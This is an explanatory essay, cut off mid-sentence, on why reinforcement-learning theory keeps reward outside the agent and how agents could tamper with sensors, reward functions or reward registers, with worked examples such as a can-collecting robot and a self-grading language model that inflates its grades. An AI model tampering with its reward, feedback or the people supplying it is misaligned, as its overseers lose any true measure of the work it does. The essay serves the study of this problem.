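# Why reinforcement-learning theory keeps reward outside the agent's control, and what fails when the reward is stored in the agent's environment

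## Agents, environments, rewards and optimal policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and the agent's objective is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Researchers have trained programs this way to play chess and Go, to control robots and to answer questions in ordinary language. The designer sets the task by choosing the rewards, such as plus one for each empty can a robot picks up or minus one for each time step it spends in a maze.

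Reinforcement-learning theory treats the reward as given, but a real machine has to produce it. A sensor measures the outcome, code turns the measurement into a number, and memory holds the number until the learning algorithm reads it. An agent that can reach those parts can also get a high reward by interfering with them and leaving the task undone, which researchers call reward tampering. Asking whether the best possible agent would do this, and whether trained systems do, requires some standard vocabulary.

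### The Markov decision process

Most of the theory models the problem as a Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the usual account of this model. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, and the environment responds with a new state $s'$ and a reward $r$. The transition probability $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the chance of each possible response, and it depends only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property. Sutton and Barto treat it as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future. By convention, the environment also includes whatever computes the reward.

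A policy is a rule for acting. For each state, it fixes the probability of each action. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, and it usually gives later rewards less weight:

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If rewards are bounded, a value below 1 keeps an infinite sum of discounted rewards finite. The discount factor also determines how much later rewards count, and at $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return when the agent starts in that state and follows that policy.

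An optimal policy has a value at least as high as that of every other policy, in every state. A finite process always has at least one. It may have several, but they all share the same values, written $v_*$, and these satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_*(s')\,\bigr]$$

For each action, the sum averages the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The value of $s$ is the largest of these averages. An agent that knows $v_*$ can act optimally by looking one step ahead, because $v_*$ already accounts for later rewards.

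Sutton and Barto illustrate the equation with a robot that collects cans in an office and whose battery is either high or low. They leave the quantities as symbols, so the numbers here are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Searching brings in 3 cans on average and waiting for people to bring cans brings in 1. A search on a high battery leaves it high with probability 3/4 and low otherwise. A search on a low battery leaves it low half the time. The other half of the time the battery dies, the robot collects nothing and loses 3 points, and someone rescues and recharges it. Recharging earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the values that solve the equation are 12.5 for a high battery and 10 for a low one:

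| Battery | Action | Reward now + 0.8 × value of next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | 3 + 0.8 × (¾ × 12.5 + ¼ × 10) | **12.5** |
| High | Wait | 1 + 0.8 × 12.5 | 11 |
| Low | Search | (½ × 3 − ½ × 3) + 0.8 × (½ × 12.5 + ½ × 10) | 9 |
| Low | Wait | 1 + 0.8 × 10 | 9 |
| Low | Recharge | 0 + 0.8 × 12.5 | **10** |

The optimal policy is therefore to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. A robot that always waits gets a discounted return of only 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If $\gamma$ were 0, a robot with a low battery would wait forever, since recharging gives no immediate reward. The cans affect the calculation only through the reward numbers, so an action that made the robot's can counter read 100 would be added to the table and evaluated like any other.

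### An ideal, and how far training falls short of it

Finding an optimal policy by solving the Bellman optimality equation requires exact knowledge of the environment, enough computing power and a state with the Markov property. Sutton and Barto say these conditions rarely hold in practice. Backgammon meets the first and third, but it has about 10<sup>20</sup> states, and they estimated that solving it would take thousands of years on the computers of their day. Learning algorithms therefore approximate the solution. The backgammon program TD-Gammon played with exceptional skill, even though it may have chosen badly in a large share of all possible positions that never come up in games against experts.

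So a theorem that the optimal policy tampers with its reward does not show that a given training run will reach that policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) calls this shortfall the "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward function the designers supplied and the one that would best explain the trained agent's behaviour. Rewards that come too rarely can cause this gap, as can too little exploration.

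Theorists study the optimum anyway, and Everitt and Hutter (2018) give the usual reason in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. They take the optimal policy as a good indication of what an agent will strive towards, and they expect agents to come closer to ideal reasoning as they grow more intelligent. That seems a reasonable guess about general competence, but it is an empirical question whether it also holds for tampering, which an agent may never have tried during training.

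### Hidden states, and an agent that considers every computable world

The can-collecting robot can read its state from its battery gauge, but most agents cannot observe the state directly. In a partially observed process, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, whose probability depends on the hidden state. Different states can produce the same image, so one observation is often not enough to choose a good action. A history-based agent therefore chooses its actions based on everything it has done and received so far.

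Partial observation affects the reward too. Everitt and Hutter point out that in the real world the reward always depends on some observation of the state, which can go wrong, although theorists often write the reward as a function of the hidden state itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) distinguishes the true reward, which depends on the state and scores the task the designer intended, from the observed reward, which depends on the observation and is the only one the agent maximises. In the paper's example, a language model answers a question, grades its own answer between 0 and 1, and receives the grade as its reward. It maximises this reward by always giving itself a 1, even if the answer is nonsense.

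Marcus Hutter carried the history-based agent to its limit in 2000 with a model called AIXI. AIXI starts without knowing which environment it is in, and it takes as a hypothesis every environment that a computer program could produce. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits its choice of action at step $k$ into one line, which in a more compact notation reads:

$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \Bigl(\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Bigr) \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

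Here $x_t$ is what the agent receives at step $t$, an observation and a reward $r_t$, and the subscript $1{:}m$ means the whole sequence from the first step to step $m$, the last of the agent's life. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment, producing the observations and rewards $x_{1:m}$ when given the agent's actions $a_{1:m}$. The last sum includes only the programs whose output matches the history so far and the future being considered, and weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer therefore gets about a thousandth of the weight. The large bracket adds up the rewards from now to step $m$. The agent plans using the alternating sums and maxima, which average over what the environment may return and select the best action at each remaining step.

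AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). In any single environment, another agent may do better. How well AIXI acts also depends heavily on the choice of weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a "dogmatic prior", a starting belief that the environment will give zero reward forever if the agent ever departs from some arbitrary policy. An agent with that belief may never learn to act well.

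No computer can run AIXI exactly; a computation can only approach its choices in the limit. Since AIXI is not computable, it does not appear in any of the worlds it considers, so, as Genewein and colleagues note, it cannot regard itself as embedded in its environment. This does not rule out tampering, because a program $q$ can still describe a camera, a wire or a memory cell that the agent's actions affect and that its reward depends on. Hutter asked whether a robot run by AIXI would "take drugs", meaning hack its reward system. He thought it probably would not, since an early death would reduce its long-term reward, but that argument works only where tampering shortens the agent's life.

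### The chain that produces the reward

Even the score in a board game has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) observes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the whole apparatus the reward process. One can draw it as a chain:

world state → sensor → reward function → reward register → learning update

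The sensor turns the state of the world into data, and the reward function, usually a computer program, turns the data into a number. The reward register stores that number, and the learning update uses it to adjust the policy. In many systems, people also supply feedback that trains or corrects the reward function. The agent is supposed to raise its reward by changing the state of the world. It tampers if it instead interferes with a later step in this process, such as the sensor, the reward function or the reward register.

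In input tampering, the agent falsifies the sensor data that its reward function receives. Everitt and Hutter imagine a surveillance system that earns reward for low crime and short-circuits its cameras. Ring and Orseau's "delusion box" is the extreme case, giving an agent complete control over its own observations.

Reward-function tampering happens one step later, when the agent changes the function that computes its reward. For example, an agent that gets software updates over the air from its manufacturer could write its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum. It could instead influence the people whose feedback trains the function, which some authors call feedback tampering.

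As an example of tampering with the reward register, Everitt and Hutter describe an automated system administrator that monitors a computer's memory and notices a variable that correlates perfectly with its own reward. It sets the variable to an enormous number, then encrypts the machine so that nobody can change the value back. Overwriting the register affects only the current step's reward, so the agent has to keep overwriting it or prevent others from resetting it, whereas a changed reward function continues to give high reward on later steps.

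The learning update comes after the reward, so an agent that altered the update would change how it learns, and perhaps its later policy, without raising the number in the register. Everitt and Hutter model such changes separately, as corruption of the policy.

In *Super Mario World*, certain sequences of moves make the console run arbitrary code, so an agent could in theory set its own score. Leike and colleagues cite this case, but they call existing examples like it "somewhat contrived" and think careful software design may be enough to prevent such exploits.

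An older word for this is "wireheading". It goes back to *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954), which reported that rats would work for an electric current delivered to certain parts of the brain. Olds wrote, in an account reprinted in *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), that the first rat with a lever learned within minutes to stimulate itself about every five seconds, and that a rat that had gone 24 hours without food stopped for the current and never went on to the food.

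Authors define "wireheading" differently. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short online post, defines it as interfering directly with the reward signal, for instance by setting the reward register. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term for rewriting the reward function's source code. Africa and Ting apply it to any manipulation of the measurement process, including the sensors. "Reward tampering" is the safer general term, and a writer who uses "wireheading" needs to name the author whose definition is meant.

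### Tampering and gaming

An agent can also leave the whole chain intact and still collect a high reward for the wrong thing. An agent trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* learned to go in a small circle, repeatedly hitting the same targets and crashing into other boats, because this scored more than racing. The game counted the points correctly, but the points described the task poorly. Leike and colleagues call this reward gaming. A better reward function would in principle fix it. Tampering bypasses or changes the reward function, so improving the function may not help, and designers may have to protect the hardware, software and feedback instead. Everitt and colleagues therefore exclude gaming from their definition of tampering. In the wider literature, "reward hacking" often covers both.

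The post on terminology describes where each problem can arise. Gaming requires only a badly chosen reward function, so it can occur even in a plain Markov decision process. Input tampering requires an agent whose reward function lacks access to the true state. Tampering with the function or the register requires an embedded agent, one whose own parts or reward process belong to the world it acts on.

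The same act can be gaming or tampering, depending on the reward function the designers meant to install. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) considers an AI system that should keep a diamond in a vault but makes the diamond appear to be there when it is not. If the intended function awards a point when a diamond is in the vault, the system has tampered with the function's inputs. If it awards a point for the appearance of a diamond, the system is gaming the function, because it earned the point as the rule allowed. A model that contains only a true reward and an observed reward can't separate these cases, since both appear as a gap between the two rewards. A model that separates them has to represent both the intended reward function and the parts of the reward process that the agent can affect.

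## Why the theory puts reward beyond the agent's control

A Markov decision process contains a single reward and has no separate parts for the sensors, code and memory that produce it. These are all part of the environment. Sutton and Barto place them there in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* by the general rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it and so part of its environment.

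The rule places the boundary between agent and environment inside the body of a robot or animal. A robot's motors, joints and sensors are part of the environment, because the agent can choose the voltage it sends to a motor but cannot directly choose where the arm will be. An animal's muscles and skeleton are part of the environment for the same reason. The agent can be a very small part of a machine. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of a program that monitors a robot's battery and sends commands to its control system. That agent's environment is the rest of the robot and the robot's surroundings.

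Sutton and Barto accept that the body of a robot or animal presumably computes its own rewards, but they always treat this computation as external to the agent "because it defines the task facing the agent". An agent that could set its own reward would have no task. If it could pick any reward from 0 to $R_{\max}$ at every step, whatever else it did, it would always pick $R_{\max}$. Every way of behaving would then have the value $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so a can-collecting robot would do equally well if it let its battery die.

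The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, but the agent may know a great deal about what lies beyond it. It may know exactly how its reward depends on its actions and still face a hard problem, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works but be unable to solve it.

"Cannot change arbitrarily" is also much weaker than "cannot influence". The can-collecting robot influences its reward every time it picks up a can, and could not learn otherwise. *The Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a draft of the textbook's opening chapter, states that the agent cannot alter the process that produces the reward, but that its actions can affect the reward directly or by changing the state of the environment. The published chapter omits the sentence about altering the process. That sentence would have been hard to defend as a general truth, because if the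 process is part of the environment, and actions change the environment, then nothing in the model prevents an action from changing the process.

### Goals as a received signal

Reward can define a task only if a stream of numbers can express what the designer wants. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a "received" scalar signal, meaning single numbers that the agent gets from somewhere else.

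In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among the dogmas. They draw on a proof by Bowling and colleagues that a reward function can capture a set of preferences only if those preferences obey five axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes, including pairs as different as a walk on the beach and breakfast. Some philosophers deny that such things are always comparable.

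This criticism is about which goals a reward function can express, not whether the agent receives the correct reward. Even if a goal satisfied all five axioms and the designer wrote the function perfectly, the agent could still receive the wrong number because a sensor failed. Another of the three dogmas is closer to that problem. Abel and colleagues criticize an "environment spotlight", meaning that the field has a standard mathematical model of the environment but none of the agent. They argue that the field's basic mathematical language therefore mostly leaves out questions about the agent-environment boundary and about embedded agents.

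### Three separate claims

The textbook's diagram of the standard setup has one box for the environment, which sends the agent both the state and the reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) instead shows a separate "reward channel" from a supervisor to the agent, and the state of the environment cannot disturb this channel. A reader who compares the diagrams may conclude that reward comes from the environment only in the textbook's version.

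The textbook's diagram shows which side of the boundary the reward comes from, while the other diagram shows whether anything can change the reward before it arrives. In both, the agent's reward depends on the state of the world, such as whether a can has landed in the robot's bin.

At least three claims are in play here:

- Reward is external. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns the reward.
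- Reward follows a fixed function. The same action in the same state always gives the same probabilities of each reward.
- The observed reward equals the true reward, whatever the agent does. Kumar and colleagues call this the secure feedback assumption.

The secure feedback assumption can fail while the other two claims hold. Suppose a switch in the office makes the robot's can counter go up even when there are no cans. The reward still comes from outside the agent, and it still follows a fixed function, because flipping the switch has the same effect each time and $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ includes that effect. Even if the robot could replace the counter's software, a theorist could recover a fixed function by including the installed software in the state.

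The secure-feedback assumption cannot be repaired in this way. It compares two rewards, and a Markov decision process contains only one. The standard notation therefore cannot express a case in which the assumption is false, which makes it easy to assume secure feedback without noticing.

The claim that the reward function is fixed needs more care when a system learns its reward function while it acts, such as from human feedback. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* defines two conditions for such a learning process. The process is "unriggable" if the agent cannot steer it towards a reward function that is easier to maximise. It is "uninfluenceable" if it works by learning facts about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

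A task can be badly chosen even when the feedback is secure, as happened with the *CoastRunners* boat. Kumar and colleagues separately assume that the specified task captures what the user wants.

### What the claims make possible

If the reward is external and follows a fixed function, theorists can score all policies on the same scale. In a finite process, at least one optimal policy uses no randomness and doesn't change over time.

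A fixed function also helps explain why learning settles down. Let $Q(s,a)$ be an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. One round of improvement replaces each estimate with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Write $TQ$ for the result, and apply the same step to a rival set of estimates, $Q'$. The immediate reward is the same in both calculations, so it cancels when one subtracts them:

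$$|TQ(s,a) - TQ'(s,a)| \le \gamma \max_{s',a'} |Q(s',a') - Q'(s',a')|$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$, each round shrinks the largest disagreement by at least a fifth, so after twenty rounds at most about 1% is left. All starting estimates therefore converge to the same answer. If the reward function depended on the agent's current estimates, the rewards would not cancel and the argument would fail.

The Q-learning algorithm makes a similar correction after each experience. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, cite the well-known result that Q-learning converges to the optimal policy in the limit. The result holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

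Other theorems say how well an agent does with limited data. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, gives a simple one for decisions that last a single step. A learner fits a reward predictor to recorded data and then takes whichever action has the highest prediction. Suppose the recorded policy tried every action with probability at least $1/C$ in every situation, the true reward function is among the candidates, and the predictor's mean squared error is within $\epsilon$ of the best candidate's. The expected reward is then at least

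$$v^* - 2\sqrt{C\epsilon}$$

where $v^*$ is the most that any policy can expect. With two equally common actions and $\epsilon = 0.005$, the shortfall is at most 0.2. For agents that learn as they act, theorists often bound the regret instead, meaning the total reward lost compared with an optimal policy.

These proofs do not use the secure feedback assumption. They hold for whatever rewards the agent receives, so an agent with a corrupted reward can converge, with the usual guarantees, to the best policy for that corrupted reward. The assumption is needed to conclude from the theorem that the agent will do the task.

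### Noise and systematic error

A reward can be unreliable without misleading the agent. The Bellman optimality equation uses only the average reward for each state and action, $r(s,a)$, which one can see by writing it as

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \Bigl[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_*(s') \Bigr]$$

Suppose the observed reward is the true reward plus a random error, and the error averages zero for every state and action. Then $r(s,a)$ is unchanged, and so are the optimal policies. For example, the robot's counter might show twice the correct number of cans half the time and zero the other half. The values of the high-battery and low-battery states would still be 12.5 and 10.

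Noise slows learning because the agent has to try each action more often to estimate its average reward. After $n$ tries, the estimate's typical error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many tries.

Now suppose the counter is accurate except that it adds three phantom cans whenever the robot waits. Waiting really brings in 1 can on average, but the robot observes 4:

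| Policy, starting with a high battery | Observed return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Search when high, recharge when low | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Always wait | 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 | 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 |

Always waiting is now the optimal policy for the observed reward, and it gives up 60% of the true return. More data won't help, because the robot would only estimate the wrong average more precisely.

Errors in the observed reward are harmful when they differ between actions or states, because an agent can collect more observed reward by seeking them out. If the task never ends and the counter adds three cans on every step, whatever the robot does, every value rises by 15 and the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that can end, even a constant error matters, because the agent may be able to prolong or shorten the task. In tampering, the agent's own actions cause the error.

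### Why games and simulators are safe

In a computer game, the rules define the true score. The program calculates it from the exact state of the game and stores it where legal moves can't reach it, except through bugs like the one in *Super Mario World*. The observed and true rewards therefore agree by design. Research simulators work the same way. The code that calculates the reward reads the simulated world but isn't an object in it.

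Outside a simulator, the supervisor is usually part of the world the agent acts on. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The assistant could raise its ratings by getting the user addicted to games, because the user's preferences would then be easier to predict and satisfy.

In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) observes that most reinforcement-learning research assumes a meaningful reward at every moment, usually from a hand-programmed function. Success in this research is therefore weak evidence that feedback is secure in other settings, because the assumption could hardly have failed in much of this work.

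### Evaluation and training feedback

A Markov decision process uses a single reward both to measure how well a policy does the task and to give the agent a signal to learn from. Singh and colleagues separated these uses by analogy with evolution. A fitness function scores an agent's whole life, and the agent learns from a reward function during that life. They define the best reward function as the one that produces agents with the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

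They tested this with a simulated agent on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for each time step it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers compared 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

The most direct choice, a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. It therefore penalized thirst by 0.04, even though the fitness function ignores thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a lot. Under some other reward functions, the agent spent far more time not thirsty but had lower fitness.

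This is hard to reconcile with Sutton and Barto's advice that reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. They warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may take them and lose the game. The grid experiment suggests that rewarding a subgoal can help an agent with a limited lifetime, but only within a narrow range. The researchers could find that range because they had a separate measure of success.

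Kumar and colleagues apply the distinction to tampering. The person who defines the task supplies the evaluation metric, and the person who builds the agent chooses the feedback, such as rewards or demonstrations. The agent cannot alter the metric, because it is part of what the task means, but it may be able to alter the feedback, because a process in the same world produces it. Even an exact copy of the true reward function may be altered in this way once it runs on a physical machine.

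The distinction also clarifies what counts as corruption. A designer may deliberately train an agent on something other than the evaluation metric, as with the thirst penalty, without corrupting the feedback. Kumar and colleagues propose modeling corruption as a function that maps the feedback the provider gave to the feedback the agent observed. Feedback is secure when the two are always the same.

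### Where to draw the boundary

The part that computes the reward is often called the critic, and the usual diagram puts it in the outside world. Singh and colleagues consider this seriously misleading for animals, whose reward signals come from inside, for example from the dopamine system. They divide the environment into an external part, the world around the organism, and an internal part, everything in the organism except the agent. The critic goes in the internal part, so it is inside the organism but outside the agent. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, keep this arrangement and say it does not materially change the theory.

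Reinforcement-learning theory doesn't have to put reward beyond the agent's control, because it makes almost no demands on where the reward comes from. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, says that a well-posed problem needs only a bounded function that assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action. He sees this as an advantage, since it has let researchers apply one theory to many kinds of problem without first settling how each reward arises. The theory therefore also covers rewards from addictive drugs and electrical stimulation of the brain. By this standard, the rats that Olds and Milner studied were learning successfully, since pressing the lever raised the reward signal.

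Moving the critic into the organism does not protect it from the agent. Barto notes that an agent's actions can also be internal, such as secreting a hormone or adjusting a processing parameter. Such actions affect the internal environment, which contains the critic.

Sutton and Barto let the boundary between agent and environment depend on the model's purpose. A driver's actions could be pressing the pedals, applying torque to the tyres, twitching muscles or choosing where to go. Jiang shows that where the boundary is drawn has mathematical consequences. Programs that play Atari games commonly shrink the screen image before learning from it, and the shrinking can be counted as part of the agent or the environment. The program runs identically either way, but the optimal value function is generally different.

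Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and only one possible action, which gives a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. If preprocessing makes the situations look alike, one can also describe them as a single situation with an average reward of 0.5. For a learner that always predicts 0.5, a standard theorem guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5 under the merged description but only −0.5 under the original one, even though the learner and its data are the same. The expected return of any fixed policy, averaged over starting states, is also the same wherever one draws the boundary between agent and environment.

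This argument is about how the agent processes its observations, and Jiang takes the reward in each record as given. A designer cannot secure a reward by redrawing the diagram, because whether the robot can reach the can counter is a physical fact. A policy that runs up the counter collects the same observed return whether a theorist assigns the counter to the robot or to the office.

That fact can change as an agent becomes more capable. Gupta, in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the line between actions and observations can move as the agent's control and understanding grow. For reward, the two halves of the textbook's rule then conflict. If an agent learned to set its reward register arbitrarily, the register should become part of the agent. But the reward is supposed to define the task, so it has to stay outside. To study such an agent, a theorist can keep the register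 in the environment and specify which actions change its contents.

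## A reward register inside the environment: the smallest model

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out that the physical system computing the reward is a modifiable part of the world. The simplest part of that system to model is the reward register. For the can-collecting robot, this means counting the register's contents as part of the state.

The full state is now a pair $(s, x)$, where $s$ describes the robot and the office and $x$ is the number in the register. The reward for each step is whatever the register reads at the end of that step. Normally the can counter writes the true reward into the register every time. But $s$ also includes facts such as whether the wire from the counter is intact. If the robot cuts that wire, the register keeps its old value, and if the robot can write to the memory itself, the register holds whatever the robot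 wrote. The Bellman optimality equation becomes

$$v_*(s,x) = \max_a \sum_{s',x'} p(s',x' \mid s,x,a)\,\bigl[\,x' + \gamma\, v_*(s',x')\,\bigr]$$

With the register included, the model is still an ordinary decision process. The definition in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* requires finite sets of states, actions and rewards. A register has finitely many settings, so the set of states stays finite, although a 64-bit register multiplies the number of states by $2^{64}$. The Markov property also still holds, because the state now includes any earlier value the register still stores.

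The usual guarantees for finite processes therefore still apply, including the existence of an optimal policy. The proof in *The Fundamental Theorem*, a lecture from RL Theory's online course, works for any table of rewards, including one filled with readings from a register that the robot can overwrite.

What fails is the link between a high reward and a finished task. The lecture defines $\nu^\pi(z,a)$ as the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $z$, with later times discounted. The return is the sum of these numbers multiplied by the rewards. If $z$ stands for the full state, register included, then

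$$\text{observed return} - \text{true return} = \sum_{z,a} \nu^\pi(z,a)\,\bigl[\,r_{\text{observed}}(z,a) - r_{\text{true}}(z,a)\,\bigr]$$

The difference is zero for a policy that visits only states where the register is correct. But an optimal policy maximises the observed return, and increasing the difference raises that return just as well as delivering cans does.

### When tampering pays

Suppose the register reads 1 if the robot has just delivered a can and 0 otherwise, and honest work delivers a can on 60% of steps. Honest work then earns 0.6 a step on average. To tamper, the robot must spend $k$ steps opening its casing and fixing the register at 1. It earns nothing during those steps, and afterwards the register reads 1 for ever. The two returns are

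$$\text{work: } \frac{0.6}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{tamper: } \frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

so tampering is optimal when $\gamma^k > 0.6$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ that allows up to 4 steps of preparation, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it allows up to 50. The table assumes that the robot does no work after it tampers.

| Discount factor | Policy | Observed return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Work | 6.00 | 6.00 |
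| 0.9 | Tamper, $k = 4$ | **6.56** | 0 |
| 0.9 | Tamper, $k = 5$ | 5.90 | 0 |
| 0.99 | Work | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.99 | Tamper, $k = 50$ | **60.5** | 0 |
| 0.99 | Tamper, $k = 51$ | 59.9 | 0 |

With $k = 50$, the robot gains less than 1% in observed reward and its owners lose every can.

If the robot works for a while and then tampers, its return is a weighted average of the two formulas, so it does best to start tampering either at once or never. Once it has started, it has more reason to finish because fewer steps remain. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $k = 6$, a robot with an intact register works honestly forever. But if an accident completes the first two steps of tampering, the same optimal policy carries out the remaining four. Checking an optimal policy only from its usual starting state can therefore miss tampering that it would do from other states.

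Without discounting, a robot that runs for $T$ steps earns $0.6T$ by working and $T - k$ by tampering. Tampering earns more when $T > 2.5k$, so 50 steps of preparation are worthwhile in any run longer than 125 steps.

The return from tampering also depends on the largest number the register can hold. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learners, includes a grid with one tile where an agent can replace all its later rewards with the largest feasible number, about 10<sup>16</sup>. If the robot's register could hold that number while honest work still earned 0.6, tampering would give a higher discounted return at $\gamma = 0.9$ even after about 350 steps of preparation.

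Once the robot has fixed its register, every action earns the same reward. RL Theory notes that such ties between actions are extremely common. The robot could collect cans for ever and still be optimal, so optimal behaviour can produce the zeros in the table but does not have to. The problem is that the reward no longer gives the robot any reason to prefer collecting cans to standing still.

### Tampering without delay

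Africa and Ting prove a result for an agent that can produce the maximum reward immediately. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on an observation, which here is the register's reading. An action is "task-focused" if it affects the observation only by changing the state of the world. Their Lemma 1 assumes an action $a_w$ that meets three conditions:

- Manipulation: whatever the state, $a_w$ gives an expected observed reward of 1.
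- Task limit: no task-focused action gives an expected observed reward above some number $r_{\text{task}} < 1$.
- Availability: the agent can take $a_w$ in every state.

Let $Q_*(s,a)$ be the expected observed return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The lemma states that $a_w$ beats every task-focused action $a$, in every state and at every discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1:

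$$Q_*(s,a_w) - Q_*(s,a) \;\ge\; 1 - r_{\text{task}} \;>\; 0$$

An agent that always takes $a_w$ receives 1 on every step, for a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$. No policy can do better, because 1 is the maximum reward, so every state has the optimal value $1/(1-\gamma)$. Taking $a_w$ therefore gives 1 now and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later, while a task-focused action gives at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later. The difference is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$.

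Working for one step without tampering lowers the robot's observed return by 0.4, and never tampering lowers it by $0.4/(1-\gamma)$, or 40 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Tampering raises the observed reward immediately, so the robot would choose it at any discount factor, even if it maximized only its next reward.

The lemma rules out task-focused actions as optimal, but $a_w$ need not be the only optimal action, since another way of manipulating the register may also give 1. For the language model that grades itself, a good answer graded 1 gets the same reward as nonsense graded 1. The models that Africa and Ting trained this way did inflate their grades.

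In the lemma, the agent has to manipulate the register on every step. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, considers a single action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant $\bar r$, which is more than twice the largest genuine reward. The agent's return is then $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, more than any policy can achieve without tampering. This proof counts the new reward from the step in which the agent acts. If the constant started one step later and the action itself earned no reward, the factor of two would guarantee tampering only for discount factors of at least 1/2.

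### What happens without each premise

Everitt and colleagues count an event as an instrumental goal for an agent if the agent can cause it and it would increase the agent's observed reward. Tampering is not such a goal if the agent can't tamper or if tampering wouldn't increase its observed reward.

If the robot cannot reach the register, and the reading changes only when it delivers cans, the observed and true rewards agree and the optimal policy does the task. Engineers guard a register to achieve this. A partial guard, which leaves the register reachable from a few places, breaks the proof of Lemma 1 because states far from those places no longer have the value $1/(1-\gamma)$. But it does not remove the incentive to reach the register. The trip adds to $k$, and the robot still goes if $\gamma^k$ is above 0.6.

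The task limit matters because tampering can gain only the reward that honest work leaves unearned. If honest work earned 0.9 a step, a robot with $\gamma = 0.99$ would accept only 10 steps of preparation instead of 50. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess agent that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and that modifies its sensors to report the maximum once it is intelligent enough. But an agent that won every game would already be getting the maximum, so any delay or risk would make tampering the worse choice. Being very good at a task can therefore weaken the incentive to tamper, if honest work can earn the maximum reward.

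Everitt and colleagues mention the extreme case in which the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, so the agent gains nothing by tampering. This is not a useful design, because every policy is optimal and the reward no longer specifies a task.

A ceiling on the total reward works differently from a ceiling on each step's reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) studied an agent that must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It is rewarded for reaching the goal and for relieving three "needs" that build up over time. If $D_t$ is the sum of the squared needs at step $t$, the second reward is $D_t - D_{t+1}$. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, so the total cannot exceed the starting value of $D$, which is 0.75. An extra action resets the needs to zero and does nothing for the task. This is input tampering because it falsifies the reward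 function's input, but the same arithmetic would apply to a register.

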